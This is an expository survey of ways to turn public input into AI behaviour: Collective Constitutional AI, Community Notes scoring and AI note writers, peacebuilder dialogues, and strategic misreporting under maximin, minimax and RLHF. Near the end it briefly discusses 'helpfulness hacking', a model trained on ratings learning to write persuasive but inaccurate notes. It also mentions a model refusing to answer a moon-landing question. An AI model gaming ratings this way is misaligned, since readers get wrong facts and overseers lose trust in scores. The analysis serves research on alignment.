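In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis scores to choose principles for training a language model. Anthropic was already using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model uses written principles to compare pairs of answers, replacing some of the human comparisons in RLHF. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the results of replacing the company's principles with the public's.

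The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The researchers removed some statements because participants wanted things that training on principles couldn't achieve, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

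Polis divided the participants into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The groups' views were not very different. On the median statement, the percentages of participants who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the company's own constitution, so that the two models would be comparable. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. Neither group's rate can exceed 1, so every statement that passed had an estimated agreement rate of at least 72% in both groups. The cutoff was this high partly because of the document's length, and a longer document would have included less popular statements.

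*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly right. A statement that everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one agreed with would have had about 82% support overall but a score of 0.50, too low to pass. The description is more accurate for minorities that the clustering didn't pick out. A statement that a tenth of each group opposed and everyone else agreed with would have scored 0.81 and passed.

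The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The company had drawn on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while most of the public's principles seemed to be the participants' own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behavior, while the company's principles focused more on preventing bad behavior.

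Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public and Standard models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. The Standard model had a small lead on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question omits the information needed to answer it.

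The models also responded differently to controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. But the Public model declined more often to give an opinion on survey questions about politics, so its answers matched the views of every ideological group less well than the Standard model's did, by two to three percentage points.

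Huang and colleagues didn't ask the two opinion groups whether they approved of the Public model's answers. Agreement on principles is weaker evidence of broad acceptability, because people who all want an impartial AI can disagree about whether a particular answer is impartial. The researchers also let the model resolve conflicts between principles without the public's input, and they had no direct measure of how closely it followed any of the principles.

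### Public input since 2023

Later exercises have given the public a less direct role. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, participants ranked four answers to each prompt, and a model ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. OpenAI reported that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers proposed changes based on these disagreements, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

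In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released criteria for good answers that the same participants had written or rated, on a scale from −10 to 10. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For example, on a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should give relevant Islamic context. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, and for this question it includes neither criterion. The researchers acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants, which is a predictable result of using averages. A score like Polis's would have made it harder for a criterion to stay in the core version if a whole opinion group rejected it.

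OpenAI still decides what goes into the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback among the reasons for updates, but staff from across the company approve the final text.

Other companies have held discussions instead of collecting votes on rules. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a November 2025 event with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and companies including Microsoft, Cohere and PayPal. A representative sample of 503 people from the United States and India discussed how AI agents should behave. They were cautious about using agents for high-risk medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to give final approval. Meta presents the forum as a way for companies to learn what people expect.

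Anthropic's own constitution has become harder to put to a vote. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list. The new document is 79 pages long, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Polis participants can judge a sentence in a few seconds, but they need much longer to judge a passage of argument whose meaning depends on the rest of the document. They could still vote on single amendments, or on answers that show what a passage means in practice.

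### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The participants in the 2023 experiment mostly agreed from the start. From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues worked with groups divided by a war, running a series of dialogues on Remesh with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations. The organizers defined three groups in advance: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. They made the last a separate group because its members might not fully identify with either of the others.

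Each group first held its own dialogue, and about 100 people took part in this stage. They described their values, their hopes for the future, and their "red lines", meaning actions they would not take themselves or accept from the other side. Some of these matched. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza ruled out calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. The organizers shared such results with all sides to build trust before any joint dialogue.

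Israeli Jews had set a red line against any justification of the October 7 attack. People reviewing the results worried that this would make that dialogue harder by preventing anyone from discussing why the attack happened. To resolve this, they distinguished justifying the attack, which meant claiming that it was morally right, from explaining it, which meant giving a neutral account of its causes.

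About 120 people then took part in the joint dialogue, in Hebrew, Arabic and English. They answered open questions and voted on some of each other's answers, and a model predicted how they would have voted on the rest. The researchers selected answers with high max-min agreement and added others using a measure borrowed from Community Notes, X's system for annotating posts. A GPT-4 model condensed the selected answers into clear statements. Native speakers and representatives of both sides then reviewed the statements.

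Finally, all participants voted on all the condensed statements, and the researchers recalculated max-min agreement from these votes alone. A bad prediction or a slanted summary therefore could not create a false appearance of agreement. It could still remove a statement that people would have supported, because the final vote covered only the statements kept in the earlier steps.

The published results include five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in all three groups, and five messages to people in the region. "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" ranked first among the demands. Among the messages, a call to recognize both peoples' right to self-determination had at least 96% agreement in every group, and a call to end the occupation and settlement expansion had at least 84%. The Alliance put the demands into a joint letter to use in its advocacy.

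These are high figures for people on opposite sides of a war, but the participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered to take part, and the general public might agree on much less. The groups were also small. If they were equal in size, each had about 40 members, and one vote changed a group's rate by 2.5 points. The researchers published only the joint statements intended for outside audiences, partly to prevent others from using the results to sow division, so the figures don't show how often the search for agreement failed. The study also had no comparison group, and people might have agreed on similar statements without max-min agreement or the language model.

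### People left with nothing they support

A list of statements chosen for shared approval can exclude many people on both sides. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in online comment sections, where a platform picks a few comments to highlight.

Adapting one of their examples, suppose a platform has three red users and three blue users and highlights three comments. One moderate on each side approves of the same three moderate comments. The other two red users approve only of a red comment, and the other two blue users only of a blue one. Each moderate comment has an agreement rate of one-third on both sides, while the red and blue comments have a rate of zero on the opposing side. Ranking comments by max-min agreement or by the product of the two sides' rates would select the three moderate comments, so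 four of the six users would see nothing they approve of.

Revel and colleagues add a requirement called **justified representation**. If a platform with n users highlights k comments, then in any group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same comment, at least one member must approve of a highlighted comment. Here n/k is 2, so the platform has to include the red comment and the blue one, leaving one place for a moderate comment. Every user then sees something they approve of.

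Like the proportional veto, this requirement protects groups that nobody has named in advance, and it doesn't use information about people's politics or background. But the protection is weak, because a group of 40 counts as represented even if only one of its members likes anything on the list.

### The price of representation

To measure how much the representation requirement lowers the total score, Revel and colleagues divide the highest total for any k comments by the highest total for any k comments that meet the requirement. This ratio, the price, is 1 when the requirement doesn't lower the highest total. In the example, the three moderate comments have a total max-min score of 1 and the representative set has a total of one-third, so the price is 3. Under max-min agreement the price can be as high as k, so this is the worst possible case with three comments.

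It is much lower when users fall into a few like-minded groups. Suppose each of γ groups has a comment that all its members approve of. The platform can represent everyone with γ comments and give the remaining k − γ places to the highest scorers, so the price is at most

k / (k − γ).

With eight comments and two groups, that is 1.33. The loss is larger in the first example because the moderates share no comment with the rest of their own side.

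The researchers tested the justified representation requirement on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble, from two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments by each of three scores: the number of people who approved, max-min agreement among left-, center- and right-leaning participants, and a text classifier's rating of qualities such as respect and reasoning. They selected comments again with an algorithm that guarantees the requirement is met.

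| Score | Unrepresented before | Unrepresented after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who approved | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Max-min agreement | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

A person is unrepresented if they approve of none of the eight comments. Max-min agreement left almost as many people unrepresented as simple popularity did, and its selections met the requirement on only half of the questions. Enforcing the requirement lowered the total score by about 6%, far less than in the worst case, where the score would fall by a factor of 8. The algorithm never needed more than two comments to meet the requirement.

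Even these prices are probably too high, because the algorithm doesn't always find the best representative set. The classifier's selections already met the requirement on all ten questions, so the true price there was 1. The measured price was 1.18 only because the algorithm still replaced some comments.

The evidence has gaps. A model predicted most of the votes, so some of the people counted as represented might not have approved of any comment. The researchers also reranked old comments without testing how users would respond to the new selection.

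A comment section can easily represent both groups, partly because a blue user can ignore a highlighted red comment. A principle in an AI system's constitution affects the answers that everyone gets, so including one that only red users support would impose it on blue users too. Including a principle from each side could give the model contradictory instructions.

Justified representation would also have changed little in the 2023 constitution. Every principle had at least 72% agreement in both groups, so almost any group of participants would have included someone who approved of at least one. A minority could have counted as represented and still lost the principle it cared about most. When a system can give only one answer, k is 1, so the requirement applies only if there is an answer that everyone approves of.

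## Community Notes: publishing only what opposing raters find helpful

Polis and Remesh rank statements, and the organizers of a discussion decide how many of the top ones to use. Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to misleading posts, has a fixed threshold and publishes nothing if no note reaches it. Volunteers write short notes with links to their sources, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced their own versions.

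### How the algorithm discounts one-sided support

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm they developed at Twitter. It counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0 (X now counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5). It predicts the rating r that person u gives note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating across the system, i_u is the person's leniency, and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. The person's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n. Both are single numbers that can be positive or negative, so their product raises the prediction when the person and the note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. The algorithm estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that best reproduce the recorded ratings, without using any information about anyone's politics. *AI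 Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative viewpoints correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones to right-leaning patterns.

Suppose the average rating is 0.5 and everyone is equally lenient. Two notes each have 100 raters, 90 with a viewpoint of +1 and 10 with a viewpoint of −1, and each note gets 90 "helpful" ratings.

| Note | "Helpful" among the 90 | "Helpful" among the 10 | General helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
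|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shared | 81 | 9 | 0.40 | 0 |

For the one-sided note, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which fits the ratings exactly. The viewpoint term accounts for all of the note's support, so its general helpfulness is zero. Both groups approve of the shared note equally, so its viewpoint term is zero and the extra 0.40 counts as general helpfulness. X publishes a note when its general helpfulness is at least 0.40, so only the shared note appears.

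If the one-sided note had ratings only from the larger group, a general helpfulness of 0.5, a viewpoint of 0.5, or any mixture adding up to 0.5 would fit those ratings equally well. The algorithm chooses among these by penalizing large values, five times as heavily for general helpfulness as for viewpoint. The total penalty is smallest at about 0.08 for general helpfulness and 0.42 for viewpoint, so the note stays far below the threshold until people on the other side support it too.

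In this example, the general score is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus 0.5, whereas maximin would use the approval of the less satisfied side. A note that satisfies 100% of one side and 60% of the other scores 0.30 and fails, while one that satisfies 100% and 80% scores 0.40 and passes. Since neither side can exceed 100%, the 0.40 threshold means that a published note must satisfy at least 80% of each.

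In the 2022 version, the algorithm ran twice. After the first run, it removed people whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. They limited the influence of careless or hostile raters, but they could also have excluded people who sincerely disagreed with most published notes, making agreement look wider than it was.

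### Effects on people who see the notes

Birdwatch's original rule published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so it would have published both notes in the example. Wojcik and colleagues compared this rule with the new algorithm in a December 2021 survey of about 7,400 Twitter users. Some people saw misleading tweets with notes, and others saw them without. Notes chosen by the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a tweet's claim, no better than the average for all notes in the survey. Notes chosen by the new algorithm made them 41% less likely to agree. Compared with notes chosen by the baseline methods, Democrats found the new algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten.

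The 41% figure may be too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose this algorithm from several candidates. In an April 2022 survey using new notes, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. That survey did not repeat the comparison with the 84% rule. Although raters with opposing views had agreed that the selected notes were helpful, nearly 80% of Democrats in the survey found them helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

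The researchers also ran an experiment on Twitter. People randomly assigned to see notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

Later studies found larger effects on the spread of posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system for X, reviews several of them. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and doubled the odds that authors would delete them. Drolsbach and colleagues also found that people trusted notes explaining what was wrong with a post more than generic warnings.

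These estimates apply only to posts that receive a note, and many notes arrive late. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites evidence that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, and a study that found only a limited reduction in overall engagement with misinformation when the system was introduced. A note can strongly affect those who see it even if most people saw the post before it appeared.

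### The notes nobody sees

Most notes are never published. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.85 million notes written up to January 2025. Raters had found 7.9% helpful and 4.0% unhelpful, while the other 88.1% still had the status "needs more ratings", even though about 60% of all individual ratings were "helpful". *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got a published one.

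The status "Needs more ratings" covers both notes with too few ratings and notes with many ratings that mostly appeal to one side, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Of the 22,499 AI-written notes with this status in Purnell's data, only 7,040 were short of ratings. The filter for polarized notes had blocked the rest. A shortage of ratings seems to matter more for notes in general. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of all notes with this status had fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for publication.

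The algorithm also requires more ratings when support is less overwhelming. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on general helpfulness has roughly the effect of adding nine neutral ratings to every note. If s is the score a note would have with unlimited ratings of the same quality, its score after k ratings is about

s × k / (k + 9).

A note with s = 0.60 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with s = 0.50 needs 36. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had met every other condition of the main algorithm, and found that a third would pass if they got enough additional ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never get them. Among the older notes in this third, 44% had received no ratings from established contributors after the first day.

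*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), by the researcher Renee DiResta, describes a case in which more ratings would not have solved the problem. After the June 2026 primary in Los Angeles, posts falsely claimed that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. Users wrote about fifty notes to correct the claim, but none appeared because raters could not agree on facts that anyone could verify.

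Either side can block a correction, so people who believe a false claim can protect it by rejecting every note that challenges it. When a post has no note, readers can't tell whether the post is accurate, nobody has checked it, or raters disagree. Wojcik and colleagues warned that in an extreme case the algorithm might identify good notes only on trivial topics. But they also reported that it had found good notes on divisive political and health topics, so coverage of these topics is unreliable rather than absent.

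### Publishing sooner

In November 2025, X began using a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main algorithm has scored them. Laprevotte's November 2026 paper proposes another way to publish more notes, based on precedent, in which X would publish a new note if it had already published others with weaker support.

The rule compares notes on eight measures, four for each side of the viewpoint scale: the amount of support, the amount of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strongly one-sided viewpoints. It measures support and opposition relative to each rater's usual leniency. A new note must do at least as well as five published notes on every measure. If it has twice as much support on the right as a published note but slightly less on the left, that published note doesn't count toward the five. The new note also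 needs roughly eight typical supporting ratings in total, and it must still qualify if one more person strongly opposes it. A rejected note that did at least as well on every measure would block it.

Laprevotte applied the rule to records of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have published 105,019 of them, while X published 91,670. It selected about 75% of the notes that X published and 35,945 that X did not. When both selected a note, the rule selected it a median of 0.9 hours sooner.

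Laprevotte checked the quality of the additional notes using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. About 86% of these ratings were "helpful", compared with 91% for all the notes X published. The measure pools everyone's ratings, so it shows high overall approval but not whether both sides approved. The main algorithm had also firmly rejected more than a third of the additional notes. If Purnell is right that this status indicates polarized support, some of the proposal's added coverage comes from publishing notes with less agreement between the sides.

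Lowering the threshold is simpler and might work as well. When Laprevotte tried this in a reconstruction of the Gaussian scorer, random raters gave slightly better ratings to notes added only by the lower threshold than to notes added only by the precedent rule. The precedent rule would also make it easier for coordinated accounts to promote a note. Either change would reduce delays, but neither could produce agreement about a claim like the one in Los Angeles.

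### AI notes selected for approval across viewpoints

Another way to publish more notes is to write notes that more people can accept. *Supernotes* tested this by having a language model combine existing notes into a new one. For example, three unpublished notes responded to a post about President Biden's promise to cancel medical debt. One said he lacked the authority, one predicted "He's not going to do it", and one described a plan to remove medical debt from credit reports. The combined note gave the legal limit and the plan, with sources, and left out the prediction.

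De and colleagues used a model to generate 100 candidate notes for each post. A second model, trained on 2.1 million ratings, predicted how a random sample of Community Notes raters would rate each candidate, based on each rater's leniency and viewpoint. The Community Notes algorithm then turned these predictions into a score for each candidate. The system removed candidates that contained opinions, biased language or new links, and chose the highest-scoring note from the rest.

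In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the resulting note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. They also rated it more helpful than an AI summary produced without the scoring step in 61.5% of comparisons, so selecting for predicted agreement improved on asking a model for a good summary. The participants were recruited and did not know which note was which, whereas Community Notes raters choose what to rate and see a label on AI-written notes.

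In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training an LLM to write notes through reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note, and the Community Notes algorithm would calculate the note's general helpfulness from those predictions. That score would be the reward. In the earlier example, both notes had 90% approval, so a reward based on average approval would be the same for both. Under RLCF, the one-sided note would earn 0 and the shared note 0.40.

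X adopted much of this approach after it opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Its own system, the Community Writer, uses two versions of the language model Grok, one of which X trained further on Community Notes data so that its notes would be ones people find helpful. Miller and colleagues describe how the system works:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to get a published note and discards many of the others.
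2. The two Grok models research the remaining posts and write up to three candidate notes each, or decline to write any.
3. A model trained on past ratings picks the best candidate from each.
4. Other models reject notes that seem unlikely to succeed, resemble recent failures, or cite sources that don't support them.
5. After a note has at least three ratings, another model decides whether to delete it because it is unlikely to be published.

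In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while using only 22% of ratings. Among posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. Notes published per day across the whole system rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues say AI writers contributed to this increase, but X also introduced the Gaussian scorer during this period, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI writing.

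The system rewards AI writers for avoiding disputes. X sets each writer's daily note limit by its hit rate, which is roughly the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A writer that keeps trying to correct a polarizing claim will lose some of its allowance. The Community Writer's first step also discards about a quarter of the posts in its largest feed that received a published note from a human writer. Some of those posts may have had too few readers to attract enough ratings. But selecting posts for predicted agreement can leave a false claim unanswered without any rater having seen a note about it.

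A few accounts produce most AI notes. Indicator's *8 AI Bots Now Write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026) described power shifting to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". DiResta later reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs the six dominant AI writers. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and X has released the Community Writer's code, but X now designs the scoring rules and also writes most of the notes that pass them.

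### How AI notes compare with human notes

Purnell compared 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. On political subjects, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. Among notes that raters had judged either helpful or unhelpful, they found 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful. A writer that deletes notes after a few bad ratings, as the Community Writer does, can raise this helpful percentage without writing better notes.

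AI writers also work from lists of posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post. To reduce the effect of this difference, Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes that their own AI writer submitted between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X published 18% of these human notes, about twice the rate for all human notes in Purnell's data. The choice of posts therefore probably explains much of the gap Purnell found.

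X published only 13% of the AI writer's notes in this test. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes often came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker's statistical model implies that people far to the right preferred human notes. When the same people had rated both kinds of note on a post, 71% of their comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest.

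### Accuracy or agreeable wording

Raters can give reasons for their ratings, which helps show what they reward. The table gives the percentage of unfavorable ratings that mentioned each reason. Purnell's figures cover all AI writers, while Li and Bakker's cover only their own, compare notes on the same posts, and include "somewhat helpful" ratings.

| Reason | AI, all writers | Human, all writers | AI, same posts | Human, same posts |
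|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 31.9% | 31.6% | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Argumentative or biased | 21.2% | 33.3% | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 28.4% | 39.2% | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Note not needed | 50.6% | 42.4% | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes (about 10% and 11% of all ratings), but called them argumentative or biased much less often (7% and 12%). The AI notes' main advantage therefore seems to be neutral wording. Purnell's percentages slightly understate the AI notes' record on accuracy, because people rejected AI notes less often than human ones. Li and Bakker also found that people were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources (58% to 51%), and independent ratings of the cited websites supported that judgment.

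People often found AI notes unnecessary because the writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally, which can make even an accurate, neutral note useless. Purnell describes a note that correctly identified a meme character's origin but missed that the post was a pop-culture joke.

A note's substance also affects its ratings. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied notes that Grok drafts and revises in response to people's suggestions. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim improved its helpfulness score the most. Grok was most likely to use suggestions that corrected facts or added context. Even so, X published a smaller share of these notes than of notes written by people or AI alone, mainly because too few people rated them.

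Published notes seem accurate on at least some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. The rating process can also keep errors from being published. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. The note was never approved, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a tweet on them.

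DiResta built an AI writer to correct rumors before the 2026 midterm elections and learned that raters may not agree to publish a note even when it is accurate and neutrally worded. Several models choose posts, draft notes and check each other's work, and DiResta approves each note before submission. Evidence is hard to find because many state and local government websites block bots, and officials may post an explanation only on social media. The AI writer often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information.

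Training on ratings creates the opposite risk. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, and they expect that training only for the predicted score would make notes bland. If raters can't tell a well-supported claim from one that only looks well supported, training will reward both equally. Seeking acceptability can also affect accuracy through the choice of sources. Li and Bakker's note writer looks for sources from across the political spectrum to make its notes more acceptable, which could correct a one-sided search but could also favor a weak source because the other side trusts it.

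The Community Writer checks whether sources support its notes, which should prevent some errors. But Miller and colleagues measure how often and how quickly its notes succeed with raters and how many ratings they use, without independently checking the notes' accuracy. X could have experts check a random sample of its published and rejected notes. It could also ask people across the political spectrum to rate pairs of notes with the same tone and number of links, one accurate and one subtly wrong. If the wrong notes did as well as the accurate ones, training on these ratings would reward agreeable wording regardless of the facts.

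## How these rules can be manipulated

Every rule described so far uses the scores, rankings or votes that people report. When people know their reports will decide an answer, some can get a result they like better by misstating what they think.

### Exaggerated complaints

Suppose 5% of users score answer X at 0.9 and answer Y at 0.6, while everyone else scores X at 0.5 and Y at 0.8. Maximin picks Y, because Y's lowest score is 0.6 and X's is 0.5. If the small group instead reports 0.4 for Y, maximin switches to X.

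| What the small group reports | Lowest score, X | Lowest score, Y | Maximin picks | Average, X | Average, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth (X 0.9, Y 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.60 | Y | 0.520 | 0.790 |
| X 0.9, Y 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | X | 0.520 | 0.780 |
| X 1.0, Y 0 | 0.50 | 0 | X | 0.525 | 0.760 |

The small group gains 0.3 by understating its approval of Y by 0.2, and the other 95% of users lose 0.3. Only the lowest score affects maximin's choice, so a group can control the result by appearing to be the least satisfied. Minimax regret has a similar weakness. It ranks X and Y equally when scores are honest, because each leaves one group with a regret of 0.3, but the false score makes it choose X.

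Average approval still favors Y whatever the small group reports, but only because the group is small. A larger group could also change the result under this rule by exaggerating. If everyone is honest, the average favors X once the group exceeds half of users, but if the group reports 1 for X and 0 for Y, it needs only about 23%.

The other users can retaliate by reporting 0 for X. If everyone gives their favorite 1 and the alternative 0, both answers have a lowest score of 0, and maximin can't choose between them. The average becomes 0.05 for X and 0.95 for Y, so averaging gives the same result as a majority vote. Once everyone exaggerates, the scores no longer show how strongly anyone feels, which was the reason for collecting them.

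The participants who rated answers for the PARETO study had little reason to exaggerate, because their ratings didn't determine what any AI system would say. A developer that openly used such ratings to choose answers could not count on the same honesty.

### Strategic voting under minimax

Voting theorists have found the same problem in minimax approval voting, which limits how far the outcome is from any ballot. In *Approximation Algorithms and Mechanism Design for Minimax Approval Voting*, Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis give an example in which three voters must choose two of three candidates (or points for a joint statement). One voter approves a and b, another approves b and c, and the third approves only b. The pairs a-b and b-c tie, since each differs from every ballot by at most two candidates.

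If the tie-breaking rule favors a-b, the person who wants b and c can hide their support for b by approving only c. Then a-b differs from that ballot by three points, so b-c wins. The person loses nothing by casting the false ballot, because b is in the winning pair anyway.

LeGrand and colleagues proved that every method that computes the exact minimax outcome for a committee of fixed size can be manipulated. Brams and colleagues concede this but argue that the calculations are too complex for most voters to exploit. That complexity is weak protection today, because a computer can quickly check all of the roughly 2.7 million possible councils of 12 in the Game Theory Society election they studied. A manipulator would have more trouble finding out how everyone else was going to vote.

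Rules between majority voting and minimax can also be manipulated. *Manipulation of Hamming-based Approval Voting for Multiple Referenda and Committee Elections* (Barrot, Lang and Yokoo, 2017) studies a family of rules that give more weight to less satisfied voters. It proves that majority voting on each candidate is the only rule in the family that nobody can manipulate. In the paper's experiments, the share of elections that somebody could manipulate rose almost linearly as the rules moved toward minimax.

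Here too, preventing manipulation can make the outcome worse. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, for a committee of k members, any manipulation-proof rule can produce an outcome whose largest distance from a ballot is at least 2 − 2/(k + 1) times the minimum possible, or about 1.85 times for a council of 12. Electing the 12 candidates with the most approvals and breaking ties in a fixed order is manipulation-proof, and it keeps the largest distance to at most about 2.85 times the minimum.

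### The price of honesty in RLHF

Annotators can misreport their preferences when they compare answers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that each annotator values an answer by its features, such as detail or warmth, and gives each feature a personal weight. A training method is **strategyproof** if annotators can never get a better result for themselves by choosing as if they had different weights.

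Annotators can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF by misreporting their preferences. In the paper's example, a balanced answer has 0.5 of each of two features, say detail and warmth, while a detailed answer has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. An annotator who cares only about detail values the balanced answer at 0.5 and the detailed one at 0.75. An annotator who cares equally about both features values them at 0.5 and 0.375. MaxMin-RLHF picks the balanced answer. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, their apparent value for the balanced answer falls to zero. If the system must choose a single answer, it then picks the detailed one, and the annotator's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

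Training for the highest average reward can also be manipulated. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a worst case in which a single annotator pretends to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, and the trained model then gives answers that are almost worthless to everyone. But this requires one person to express a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. The 5% group in the earlier example could not do that, because the survey scale ran only from 0 to 1.

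Standard RLHF, which resembles a Borda count, gives majorities a reason to misreport their preferences as well. In the earlier case with answers P, Q and R, Borda picked the compromise, Q, although 51% of annotators preferred P. If that majority falsely ranks Q last, the Borda scores become 0.51 for P, 0.50 for R and 0.49 for Q, and P wins.

A strategyproof method would remove these incentives, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any such method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a voting rule that can elect at least three different options is strategyproof only if it always follows one fixed voter. The theorem also means that people can sometimes manipulate the Schulze rule and the proportional veto.

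Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others. All ten have the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to each of them. Choosing this shared answer gives an average reward of nearly 1, and it is the kind of compromise that aiming for broad acceptability is meant to find. A method that always follows one annotator would choose that person's favorite instead, for an average reward of about 0.1.

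This is a worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by adding assumptions. Their method estimates the weight each annotator gives to each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature. If five people's weights for warmth are −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the median is 0.3. The person at 0.9 could claim a weight of 100 without changing the median. The incentive to misreport shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, provided those comparisons cover the full range of answers the model might learn to give.

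The main assumption is that the system can adjust each feature independently. This is often untrue of real answers, since adding detail usually makes them longer.

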